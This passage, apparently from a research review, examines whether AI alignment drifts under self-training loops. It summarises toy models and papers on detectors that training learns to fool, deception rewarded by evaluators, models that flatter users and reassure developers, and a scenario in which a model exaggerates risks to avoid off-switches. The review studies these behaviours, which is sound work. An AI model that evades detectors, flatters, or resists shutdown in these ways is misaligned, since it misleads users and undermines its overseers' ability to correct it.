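If errors are 100 times as common as reversals, covert flattery ends up at 99%. Even equal rates would take it to 50%, a disastrous result for a model that started at 5%. Drift can therefore do a lot of damage without a large imbalance between the regions, if it continues for long enough.

For a random walk with no preferred direction, the ratio of *u* to *v* equals the ratio of the two regions' sizes. Training starts from a particular point and follows particular examples, so it is not such a walk. The third claim connects the size of a region to the chance of ending up there, and the argument fails without it.

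### A population of 10,000 agents

To find out how quickly drift might happen, Clymer and colleagues built two toy models. The first simulates 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and a detectability of one or zero.

At each step, each aligned agent has its own drift probability of becoming misaligned. The simulation then removes the misaligned agents whose detectability is one and keeps the undetectable ones. It replaces the removed agents with new aligned ones, whose drift probabilities and detectabilities are drawn from the values in the current population.

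The population's alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered it by about the same amount. If it fell five percentage points between steps 10 and 20, it would fall about five more between steps 20 and 40, and another five between steps 40 and 80.

Drift slows down because the process weeds out unstable agents, which resembles "survival of the flattest" in evolutionary biology. After ten steps, most of the agents that tend to drift within ten steps have done so, and the simulation has removed those whose drift was detectable. Their replacements mostly inherit lower drift probabilities, so the average time an agent takes to drift grows linearly with the number of steps.

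How fast alignment declines also depends heavily on the starting population of agents. When many agents had drift probabilities near zero, alignment declined slowly. When Clymer and colleagues changed the distribution so that very stable agents were harder to find, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the drift levelled off.

The model is more informative about how fast drift happens than about where it leads. Its rules make the damage permanent, because an undetectable misaligned agent can never become aligned again or leave the population. Its reassuring result also relies on having many agents to choose from. A developer who trains only one AI model per generation cannot replace it with a more stable one.

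### A detector that weakens with each correction

The second toy model replaces the population with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score. It has only four parameters: capability, alignment, detector bias and detector variance. Training rewards capability and the detector's reading of alignment. It also occasionally nudges alignment down a little, as a stray batch of data might. The reading is

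$$\text{reading} = \min\big(1,\ (\text{alignment}+\text{bias})\times\text{noise}\big)$$

where the noise averages one and the variance parameter controls its spread. Training can adjust the bias like any other parameter, so the bias represents how much better the model looks than it is.

Suppose there is no noise, alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0, and a nudge lowers alignment to 0.98. The reading also drops to 0.98. Because alignment and bias contribute equally to the reading, plain gradient descent corrects it by raising each by 0.01. The reading returns to 1, but alignment is only 0.99. Half of the nudge has become permanent, and the detector no longer registers it. After 50 such nudges, alignment is 0.5 and the reading is still 1.

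Noise makes the detector unreliable even when nothing pushes the model towards misalignment. Because the reading cannot go above 1, noise can only lower a perfectly aligned model's reward. Training raises the detector's bias as a margin against these errors, and the detector can later miss real misalignment as a result.

Freezing the judge prevented most of the compounding in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but it might not help when the judge is a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. Training can change that activity even if the detector stays the same.

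A model may stay aligned if fooling the detector also makes it worse at its work, such as writing code. This could happen if the detector relies on internal representations that the model needs for that work. When Clymer and colleagues represented this loss of ability by adding a small penalty on detector bias to their four-parameter model, alignment no longer fell to zero. The penalty keeps reducing the bias even when the detector's reading is perfect, so hidden misalignment can be detected and corrected again. A large enough penalty keeps the AI aligned. The four-parameter model can't be used to estimate how large the loss of ability would be in practice, and it probably differs from one detector to another.

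*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about automated tests that decide whether to accept an update. It constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a test of limited length but lowers the true score. Passing a fixed test each round therefore does not rule out a steady decline, though the proof does not show that ordinary training would produce such a chain.

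Developers could respond by improving their tests faster than models drift. Clymer and colleagues think AI systems might do much of this work. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no model is trying to sabotage it. They argue that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to check.

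### What the evidence showed

Clymer and colleagues also tested the simplest part of their hypothesis, that models drift into misalignment when nothing selects for alignment. They trained Llama 3 70B on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewards nor discourages misalignment. Before and after training, they gave the model dilemmas in which it had to choose between behaving properly and protecting itself. In one, a developer asks its model for help lobbying against a law that would require off-switches for AI systems. The model can either give an honest technical assessment or exaggerate the dangers of off-switches to preserve its freedom.

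The Llama model hardly changed. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. Clymer and colleagues could not explain the difference and called the results inconclusive. The experiment was also a weak test of accumulation, because it used ordinary fine-tuning rather than a succession of models that judged their own answers.

Clymer and colleagues found the wider evidence mixed. Other researchers had shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. On the other hand, DeepSeek did not train its reasoning model R1-Zero to be harmless or honest, yet the model's written reasoning appeared mostly benign. The misalignment that Clymer and colleagues had seen in current models generally looked like a character from the pretraining text or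 a habit that training had rewarded, rather than a goal that a model had acquired by chance.

They concluded that the hypothesis was "probably false, at least with respect to current LLM agents", and guessed that it would prove either wrong or harmless in practice. A reader who replied to Clymer and colleagues suggested another reason for doubt: damage to fine-tuning should mostly return a model to the habits it learned in pretraining, which may be incoherent or unpleasant but need not include hidden goals. That would limit the worst outcomes, but the model could still become flattering, since it can lose the habit of correcting people without acquiring any goal.

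Since that verdict in November 2025, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) has reported safety losses that accumulated as models trained on their own safe outputs. Many other findings bear on the hypothesis less directly than they seem to. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's misbehavior after one change in training is not enough to show drift across updates. To show that harm accumulates, researchers have to examine the intermediate models.

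### When AI systems design their successors

Anthropic warns that misalignment could compound in the third of three futures its article describes, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Rare failures would keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic also describes a hopeful alternative, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. The article gives no mechanism or probability for either outcome, and Anthropic says this is among the things it is least certain about.

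*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proposes an explicit mechanism for a buildup of small errors. The model places every possible program on an infinite branching tree. A program's workings determine the probability that it designs each of its possible successors. People control its fitness, meaning how much computing power they give to its descendants. Branches never rejoin (in genetic terms, there is no recombination), and no program reappears further down the tree (there is no back mutation).

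One might expect fitness to rise if people give more computing power to better programs. Harris shows that it need not, and the reason is visible in an identity that George Price published in 1972:

$$\text{change in average fitness} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\langle f\rangle} + \text{average change from parent to child}$$

Here *f* is a program's fitness and ⟨*f*⟩ is the population's average fitness. The first term is the effect of selection and is never negative, but the second can have either sign. If half the programs have a fitness of 1.1 and half 0.9, selection adds 0.01 to the average. If successors are on average 0.02 less fit than the programs that designed them, the average still falls by 0.01.

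In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor. Fitness can fall to zero because there are no alternatives to select from. A lineage in which each model trains a single replacement has the same structure. Selection still acts on the candidate answers within each round, but not on the models themselves unless developers compare several or go back to an earlier one.

### What exact copies guarantee

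Harris then looks for conditions that would prevent such a decline. The weaker one, "η-preservation", requires every program to have a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Under this condition, if the highest fitness that the population can reach or approach, *f*\*, is finite, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η*f*\*. The proof follows only the successors that are at least as fit as their parents. Once this group reaches a given fitness, it multiplies by at least η times that fitness in every generation.

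If η is 0.9 and *f*\* is 1.1, the floor is 0.99. The replacement rate in Eigen's model is calculated the same way. The floor applies only to the long-run mean, so average fitness can drop below it in some generations and may fluctuate forever.

The stronger condition, "η-locking", corresponds to copying fidelity. It requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. This preserves the program's design, whereas η-preservation allows the successor to be an entirely different program that scores as well.

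Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, η-locking with any η above zero makes average fitness converge to *f*\* and brings almost the whole population close to that value. Unlike Eigen's best type, a locked line loses no offspring to errors after the first step. If a locked line starts at 1% of a population and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation while its rivals only replace themselves, it reaches half the population in about 48 generations.

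Developers could approximate locking by keeping an exact copy of every model and letting it compete with its successors in later rounds. But the guarantee covers only fitness, so if the judge scores subtle flattery the same as an honest correction, a locked copy of an honest model has no advantage over a flattering rival.

### When deception adds to the score

The situation is worse if the deviation improves the score. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because the total can reach its maximum only when each part does.

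Locking therefore preserves whatever the score rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If users rate each answer by adding up how useful and how pleasant it is, and flattery makes answers more pleasant, selection will maximise flattery along with usefulness. Harris suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

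The independence assumption matters a great deal, because if deception made a program less capable, as fooling a detector might, programs might not be able to reach both maxima together. Harris also leaves out communication between programs, merging, and any reuse of earlier systems. Developers already merge models and return to old data, so the tree excludes some of the remedies that stop Muller's ratchet.

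Alignment can also lose out simply because it puts agents at a competitive disadvantage. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a farming economy run by language-model agents. The agents grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in more farms. Each follows a short written constitution, which it revises between rounds. When all the agents began as simple altruists, selfish variants soon took over, because giving beer away slowed an agent's expansion.

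Agents that refused to trade with selfish partners stayed aligned for longer, but they too eventually collapsed. The most durable constitution required agents to share and to exclude others only when enough of the population did the same. Chassang assumes that humans have no control, so the simulation is a poor guide to a lineage whose developers still choose the judge. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result mathematically. In its model, a fully self-directed type can displace every aligned one after human control ends, unless people continue to reward aligned systems enough to offset the disadvantage of being aligned.

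## The case that the loop corrects itself

There are two arguments that repeated self-training might shrink errors instead of accumulating them. The first concerns the preferences a nearly aligned model would have about its successors. The second is mathematical and assumes only that a model rewards the answers it already finds most likely.

### A basin of attraction

In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that small errors need not grow if an AI system is corrigible. A corrigible system helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and does not resist shutdown.

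An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseers want, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseers' preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseers would want the next version to be closer to them. Many slightly wrong starting points would then lead to the same outcome. Christiano called this set of starting points a broad basin of attraction and concluded that developers only need to get close enough to start inside it.

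Corrigibility works like back mutation in genetics, reversing some of the errors that copying introduces. Suppose that in each generation, copying errors turn 0.2% (*u*) of the answers that correct the user into flattery, and the model finds and repairs 10% (*v*) of its flattering answers. Flattery then settles at *u*/(*u* + *v*), or about 2% of these answers. But copying errors can also damage the model's disposition to make these repairs. A model that flatters its users may also assure its developers that its answers are fine, which would make flattery harder to repair. The argument works only if the model repairs its own corrigibility faster than new errors damage it.

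Christiano conceded that some small changes would push a system out of the basin. He also set aside whether a model can reliably predict its overseers' wishes in unfamiliar situations, although he expected the most important predictions to be easy. For example, a system can predict that people will object to lies without a detailed picture of human values.

Jeremy Gillen disputes that corrigibility has a basin of attraction in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen argues that nothing in the original conception of corrigibility pulls a system towards being more corrigible. A system that accepts correction lets its engineers improve its other properties, so any basin would be around those properties.

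Other critics argue that training could maintain corrigibility if developers could measure it perfectly, but that developers cannot yet observe the motive behind an action. A model might cooperate in every test and still have picked up a loyalty that would lead it to override its developers in a situation no test covers. A model with a slightly wrong goal might also diligently correct its mistakes in ways that serve that goal.

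Max Harms defends a version of the basin argument but doubts that training a model to satisfy people's immediate preferences would put the model in that basin. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposes making corrigibility a model's only goal, because competing goals give it reasons to resist correction. Essentially nobody has tried this, so the basin remains a hypothesis. It would also have little effect in today's self-preference loops, because the model scores answers but does not design its successor's training.

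### Rewarding what the model already believes

The mathematical argument comes from Fu and colleagues, who proved that a fully closed loop can stabilise itself. In their version, the model does not write out grades. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

An answer the model gives half the time gets a reward of −0.7, and one it gives 5% of the time gets −3.0. The difference in reward between two answers replaces a judge's verdict.

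How well this works depends on how decisive the model is to begin with. Fu and colleagues measure this with the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here *y*\* is the model's most likely answer to a prompt *x*, and the average runs over prompts. If the model gives its most likely answer half the time on every prompt, κ is 2, and if it does so 1% of the time, κ is 100. Long answers raise κ sharply because the probabilities of successive words multiply. If each word in a 50-word answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%, and κ is 194.

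A high κ makes a single round unreliable. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. They prove that, in the hardest cases, every self-rewarding algorithm fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where κ₀ describes the initial model, *n* is the number of training samples and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose among. Leaving out the logarithm and constants, a κ₀ of 100 and 10,000 samples give a failure rate of about 10%.

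The cut-off of one half matters because a model that always picks the most likely next word can fail to produce its most likely answer. Suppose one answer begins with "No" and has a probability of 40%, while two others begin with "Well" and have 30% each. The model will start with "Well" and give a 30% answer.

### What repeated rounds achieve

After *T* rounds, according to the main theorem, the share of prompts on which the favourite answer still has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

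$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Only the second term in the brackets depends on the initial model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples per round and *c* at 0.01, each further round cuts it by 70%, and five rounds cut it by a factor of 400. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor initial model, which a single round cannot do.

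The proof needs three assumptions. The first, realisability, is that the ideal solution to the training objective is among the models that training can produce. The second is that the minimum confidence *c*, the lowest probability the model assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, stays above zero. The third is that the margin γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up, also stays above zero throughout. A near-tie on a single prompt makes γ tiny and the bound useless. Fu and colleagues also work out the result for a simple linear model, but leave extending it to real language-model architectures as an open problem.

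Their definitions also limit how much the exponential decay can achieve. Because *c* covers the initial model too, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*. The decaying term is therefore no larger than the permanent term even in the first round, and removing it completely at most halves the bound.

The theorem defines success as confidence in the model's own favourite answer, whatever that answer is, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to preserve values. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The initial model's preferences continue to influence the result even after its indecision has stopped doing so.

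### Self-preference removes rare deviations and fixes common ones

The effect on values follows from the paper's equations, although Fu and colleagues do not work it out for deviations. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies the reference's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, and here both come from the current model. Without sampling error, the next model is therefore

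$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}$$

In this formula, β is the reciprocal of the penalty that Rafailov and colleagues call β, so a larger value means a bigger update. The paper's main objective uses this convention, but its appendix writes β for the penalty itself, which makes the exponent 1 + 1/β.

If β = 0.5 and a prompt has only two possible answers, a correction and a piece of flattery, each round raises the odds of flattery to the power 1.5. If flattery starts at 5%, its odds are 1 to 19, and one round reduces them to 1 to 83, or about 1.2%. A second round reduces flattery to 0.13%. If flattery starts at 55%, it rises to 57% after one round, 66% after three, 82% after five and more than 99% after eight. By then, few batches of candidates still contain a correction.

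When a prompt has two possible answers and the model usually behaves well on it, the loop corrects itself. Each round multiplies the logarithm of an answer's odds by 1.5, so an answer given less than half the time moves towards 0% and one given more than half the time moves towards 100%. A fixed judge multiplies the odds by the same factor every round, whereas self-preference cuts the odds of a deviation by a larger factor the rarer it is. This can contain new copying errors too. If they turn 0.2% of corrections into flattery each generation, flattery settles at about 0.21%.

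Setting β = 0.5 keeps the change per round modest in this example. Yuan and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1, which would make the exponent 11 and raise flattery from 55% to 90% in one ideal round. Real training covers only part of that distance, so the number of rounds is illustrative, but the shift is in the same direction.

A model that flatters 5% of the time on average can also have some prompts on which it already flatters more often than not. Suppose it flatters 55% of the time when users share poems, which make up 8% of prompts, and 0.65% of the time otherwise, for an overall rate of 5%. After one round the overall rate falls to 4.6%, because the rare flattery elsewhere nearly disappears, and a developer who watched only the average would see an improvement. The rate then climbs towards 8% as flattery spreads to all the responses to poems.

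The rule also acts on individual answers, and a correction can be phrased in many ways. Suppose one stock compliment has a probability of 5%, and the other 95% is split evenly among 95 differently worded corrections. The compliment is then the most likely single answer. With β still at 0.5, its share rises to 11% after one round, 28% after two, 71% after three and 97% after four. The 5% deviation replaces the corrections because its wording is more repetitive than theirs. Flattery is often formulaic, so this effect may matter more in open-ended conversation than the 50% line does.

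### Exploration cannot overturn a majority

Other forms of self-reward also favour whatever is common at the start. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse training that rewards an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same problem. They add exploration, which pulls the model back towards giving every answer equal probability. The resulting equations match a biological model in which selection competes with mutation.

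With ten possible answers and exploration below 0.1 in the paper's units, training from almost any starting point settles on whichever answer was most common initially. Above 0.28, all ten answers become equally likely. Between those values, the outcome depends on how large the most common answer's initial lead was. The upper limit resembles an error threshold, except that strong exploration erases every preference, including the good ones.

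Exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. It can keep the model producing a correct minority answer, which an outside judge might then find, but it cannot make that answer the most common one. When Hwang and Hwang trained a small model on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

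He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a similar conclusion about a wide range of methods that reward confidence or agreement. These methods all sharpen the initial model's preferences, which helps when the model tends to be confident in correct answers but fails badly when it tends to be confident in wrong ones. With every method they tried, performance rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended mainly on the initial model rather than on the training settings. Performance did not collapse when the training set was small, even if the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Their analysis excludes loops in which a model grades its answers in words, so it does not directly cover the original self-rewarding method.

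*SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, shows that a majority-vote reward pushes a correct minority answer below its initial probability. Freezing the reference limits this damage too, so the answer's probability does not keep falling just because training continues.

### Confident mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how self-reward reinforces mistakes. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a problem give the same wrong result, 30% are right, and the rest are wrong in different ways. A majority vote rewards the 60% and withholds reward from the 30%, so 90% of the answers receive the wrong reward. The more confident the model is in its mistake, the more strongly training reinforces it.

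In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, Tan and colleagues added different kinds of error to the true rewards. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. As training went on, the errors of self-rewarding methods shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and averaged its accuracy over six tests. Before training, it scored 25.7%. Training with majority voting raised this to 33.0% and training with true labels raised it to 38.9%, but training with the model as its own judge cut it to 13.4%.

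However, majority voting reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 54.8% to 47.1%. The model became more reliable overall but stopped finding some solutions it had previously found only occasionally, as one would expect if common answers drive out rare ones.

Tan and colleagues' remedy pools the answers of two models that train on different problems, gives less weight to an agreed answer when confidence in it is low, and then merges the two models. The method reached 37.5%, close to the result with true labels, and solved 52.8% of problems at least once. It works because the two models make different mistakes. If both inherited the same tendency to flatter from a common parent, pooling their answers would not reveal it.

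### When the candidates become too similar

A loop can also lose its ability to correct errors. Preference training needs candidate answers to a prompt that differ in the value the judge is supposed to favour. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the original self-rewarding method for four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4o mini score the answers. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

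DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so its updates fade as that difference disappears. Wang and colleagues prove this and describe the result as a collapse of training. For values, the result is more like a freeze, because if all the candidate answers are equally flattering, training neither removes the flattery nor adds to it. Any copying errors introduced by whatever training remains would then go uncorrected.

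To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues take the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model produced the lowest-scoring one. They also train a temporary next-generation model to supply better chosen answers. After two rounds, which took about as much computation as four ordinary ones, the model won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 19.7% for the standard method. But the current model still scores the answers. If it has come to score corrections low, the initial model's corrections will become the rejected answers, and the stronger contrast will eliminate corrections faster.

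### Collapse with a sound judge

Performance can rise and then collapse for reasons other than bad self-judgement. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models to write code and had a program grade the results. In one 200-step run, the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. The tasks and the grader stayed the same throughout. Lin attributes the collapse to training that narrowed the model around brittle patterns, and found that penalizing changes to the model did not prevent it.

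Lin also ran chains of ten short training stretches, each starting from the model the previous one produced. With the basic training method, the chains ended at an average of 11.8%. This rose to 22.2% when Lin carried forward the best model from each stretch and stopped the next stretch soon after the step at which the previous one had peaked. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others in the same batch, reached 20.7% without either measure, but still lost about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of a typical stretch. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave only 17.0%, because one of the three runs collapsed in its last stretch.

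These were losses of ability, so they are only indirect evidence about values. But they show that a sound judge is not enough to keep repeated training stable, and that saved models can be used to recover much of the lost ability.

### Steadier references and their limits

To make the loop more stable, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a KL penalty to the training objective of an existing self-improvement method in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*. They prove that the modified method converges if the model's parameters stay within a bounded region, and it outperformed the original in their tests. Convergence means that training approaches the best solution to its stated objective, so it doesn't guarantee a good result if the preferences that define that objective are flawed.

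Fu and Xue tested their merged reference at several levels of label error. With accurate labels from the outside judge, ordinary repeated DPO's win rate over the starting model rose every round, from 58.2% to 63.9%. With one label in ten reversed, ordinary DPO ended the third round at 59.7%, while DPO with the merged reference reached 68.4%.

When Fu and Xue reversed 30% of the labels, merging still helped, with a win rate of 58.9% against 53.2% for the ordinary method. When they reversed 70%, the ordinary method's win rate fell from 49.2% to 42.8% over three rounds. Merging slowed the decline, but the win rate still fell to 46.4%.

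## The case that the judge decides the direction

A third view of self-training is that a model's values move towards whatever the judge keeps, and random copying errors only scatter them around that path. The decline that Fu and Xue saw when most of the judge's labels were wrong fits this view. If it is right, developers who want to predict how a lineage's values will change should study the judge's preferences first.

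### Selection and transmission

George Price's equation, which Harris used to track the fitness of self-designing programs, works for any measurable trait. It splits the change in the trait's average into two terms:

$$\Delta\bar z=\underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}}_{\text{transmission}}$$

For the flattering model, *z* is 1 for an answer that flatters and 0 for one that corrects the user. The weight *w* is an answer's chance of entering the next training set, and *w̄* is the average chance. The selection term is positive if flattering answers are more likely to enter that set than corrections. Δ*z* is the change in *z* between a kept answer and the one the next model writes in its place, so the transmission term covers every change that selection didn't cause, including copying errors.

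Suppose the judge keeps 30% of corrections and 33% of flattering answers. Flattery makes up 5% of the candidates but 5.47% of the kept answers, so selection adds 0.47 percentage points. If copying errors then turn 0.2% of the kept corrections into flattery, they add another 0.19 points, bringing the total to 5.66%. A judge that keeps only 27% of flattering answers reverses the direction. Selection removes 0.48 points, copying errors add back 0.19 points, and flattery falls to 4.71%.

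A mild preference is therefore enough to outweigh copying errors when flattery is at 5%. The preference has less effect as flattery becomes rarer, because the judge has fewer flattering answers to reject. At 0.5% flattery, the stricter judge removes 0.05 percentage points per generation while copying errors add 0.2. The two effects balance when flattery is at about 2%. The judge therefore determines whether flattery rises or falls from 5%, but the copying-error rate still affects how much remains.

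### Two answers kept out of six

A 2026 experiment tested how well a judge's choices predict a model's values. The experimenter gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, an unwanted tendency either to choose risky gambles or to write insecure code. The experimenter measured risk-taking as the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. For insecure coding, the model answered three fixed questions about its coding habits, and a frozen copy of the original model scored how insecure the described habits were on a scale from 0 to 1.

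In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred most. The model then trained directly on those answers, and the experimenter measured the trait again on prompts outside the training set. Different runs used different judges, sources of candidates and sources of alternatives.

The simplest prediction is that the model's next value equals the average among the kept answers, which amounts to setting Price's transmission term to zero. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. It is clearly better, but well over half of the error remains.

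The experimenter then tried to explain what the judge kept with two measurements, spread and agreement. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates for one prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap between the average trait score of the kept answers and that of the whole pool. With a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.5, for example, the kept answers should average 0.2 higher than the pool. Over 367 rounds, the product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual gap. However, agreement was calculated from the same verdicts that picked the kept answers, so the 80% is weaker evidence than it seems.

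Forecasting whole runs was a harder test. The experimenter measured spread, agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round only, then applied the rule repeatedly. The forecast missed the final value by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Its average error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the movement happened in the first few rounds, and then the runs levelled off.

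Two interventions, each tried in a single run, had the effects the rule predicts. In the first run, the candidates had become nearly identical and the trait had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began to move in the direction the judge preferred. In the second run, the taste for gambling had climbed almost to its maximum. The experimenter replaced the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the trait came back down.

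One set of runs complicates the claim that the judge decides the direction. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in sampling and training, yet the trait rose in some and fell in others. The judge's agreement depends on which candidates it sees, and training keeps changing the candidates. Small chance differences early on changed the agreement, which then changed the direction. Copying error and drift can matter a great deal when a judge has no strong preference about a trait, because they can determine which preference it ends up acting on.

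To imitate this variability, the experimenter added random noise to the rule at three points: measuring the trait, choosing the answers and training on them. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones and ended about as far apart. Of the real final values, 89% fell inside bands meant to hold 80%. But the experimenter had based the size of the noise on the errors in the real runs, so some resemblance was to be expected.

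The experiment provides little evidence about very small copying errors. Its average miss of 0.081 per round is about 40 times the copying-error rate of 0.002 in the flattery example, so a steady error of 0.002 would be undetectable over a few short rounds. The models were also small, the traits were strong from the start, and the training used kept answers directly instead of preference pairs.

### Why the product needs no constant

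Animal breeders use a similar formula to predict the result of choosing parents by one trait when they care about another. Their version has a third factor, selection intensity, written *i*:

$$\text{kept average}-\text{pool average}\;\approx\; i\times\text{agreement}\times\text{spread}$$

Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the kept candidates average above the mean on the scale used to choose them. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the best of six candidates lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best 0.64. Keeping both gives an intensity of about 0.95, which is so close to 1 that leaving the factor out makes almost no difference. A sample of six tends to understate the true spread, and correcting for that raises the intensity to 1.00 or 1.10, depending on which of the usual formulas for standard deviation the experimenter used.

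Spread times agreement therefore works without a constant only because keeping two out of six happens to give an intensity close to 1. Keeping only the best of six gives an intensity of 1.27, keeping three gives 0.70, and keeping the best of twenty gives 1.87. A developer who keeps only the best of twenty should expect values to move almost twice as far per round as spread times agreement predicts.

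Even when the judge keeps two of six candidates, the approximation is rough for a trait that is either present or absent. Suppose two of the six choose the gamble and the judge keeps exactly those two. The share choosing the gamble rises from 33% to 100%, a gain of 67 points, but the product gives 47. If four of the six choose the gamble and the judge keeps two of them, the product still gives 47 points, but the actual gain is 33.

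At the start, low spread is the main limit on how fast the flattering model's flattery grows. If 5% of answers flatter, independently of the prompt, all six candidates correct the user on 74% of prompts, and the average spread is only about 0.10. A judge with an agreement of 0.1 on the remaining prompts would raise flattery by roughly one percentage point in a round. The rise then speeds up because more prompts have candidates of both kinds.

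Work on ordinary post-training also suggests that the data kept for training matter most. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model without training it, by comparing the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.74. But *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that different preference-training algorithms produced different values from identical preference data. So when a model trains on a judge's verdicts, the algorithm also affects how much of each preference the model absorbs.

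### Where repeated curation ends

In theory, if curators keep choosing among a model's outputs and each new model trains on the choices, the outputs converge on whatever the curators reward most. Damien Ferbach and colleagues gave this basic result in 2024, and Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) summarise it this way in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*.

In these models, the curator sees several candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is the curator's reward for it. With many candidates per choice, the next model's probabilities are

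$$p_{t+1}(x)\;\propto\;p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

This is the same compounding that occurs with a fixed judge and a moving reference, where a slight preference raised flattery from 5% to about half of all answers in 30 rounds. If the curator sees only two candidates per prompt and picks flattery over a correction 52.5% of the time, the same rise takes about 60 rounds.

The Alignment Drift Hypothesis concerns flaws that the judge cannot detect. Such flaws do not change an answer's reward, and answers with exactly equal rewards keep their original proportions, so the convergence result is compatible with the hypothesis.

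Most systems have more than one curator. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider a loop with two. The company that owns the model chooses which outputs it trains on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and preserve. They prove that the outcome depends on whether the two sides' favourite outputs overlap:

- If both have the same favourites, the model converges on those and loses everything else.
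- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If there is no overlap, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's choices only decide which of those become common.

The third result seems to depend on how the model treats the public's choices. In the idealised equations, the owner's selection alone sets the next model's probabilities, while the public's selection goes into a growing dataset. If both selections fed fully into the next round and each side saw many candidates, their rewards would add, and the order of choosing would not matter. Flattery would then increase if a company's judge marked it down by 0.1 and users marked it up by 0.2.

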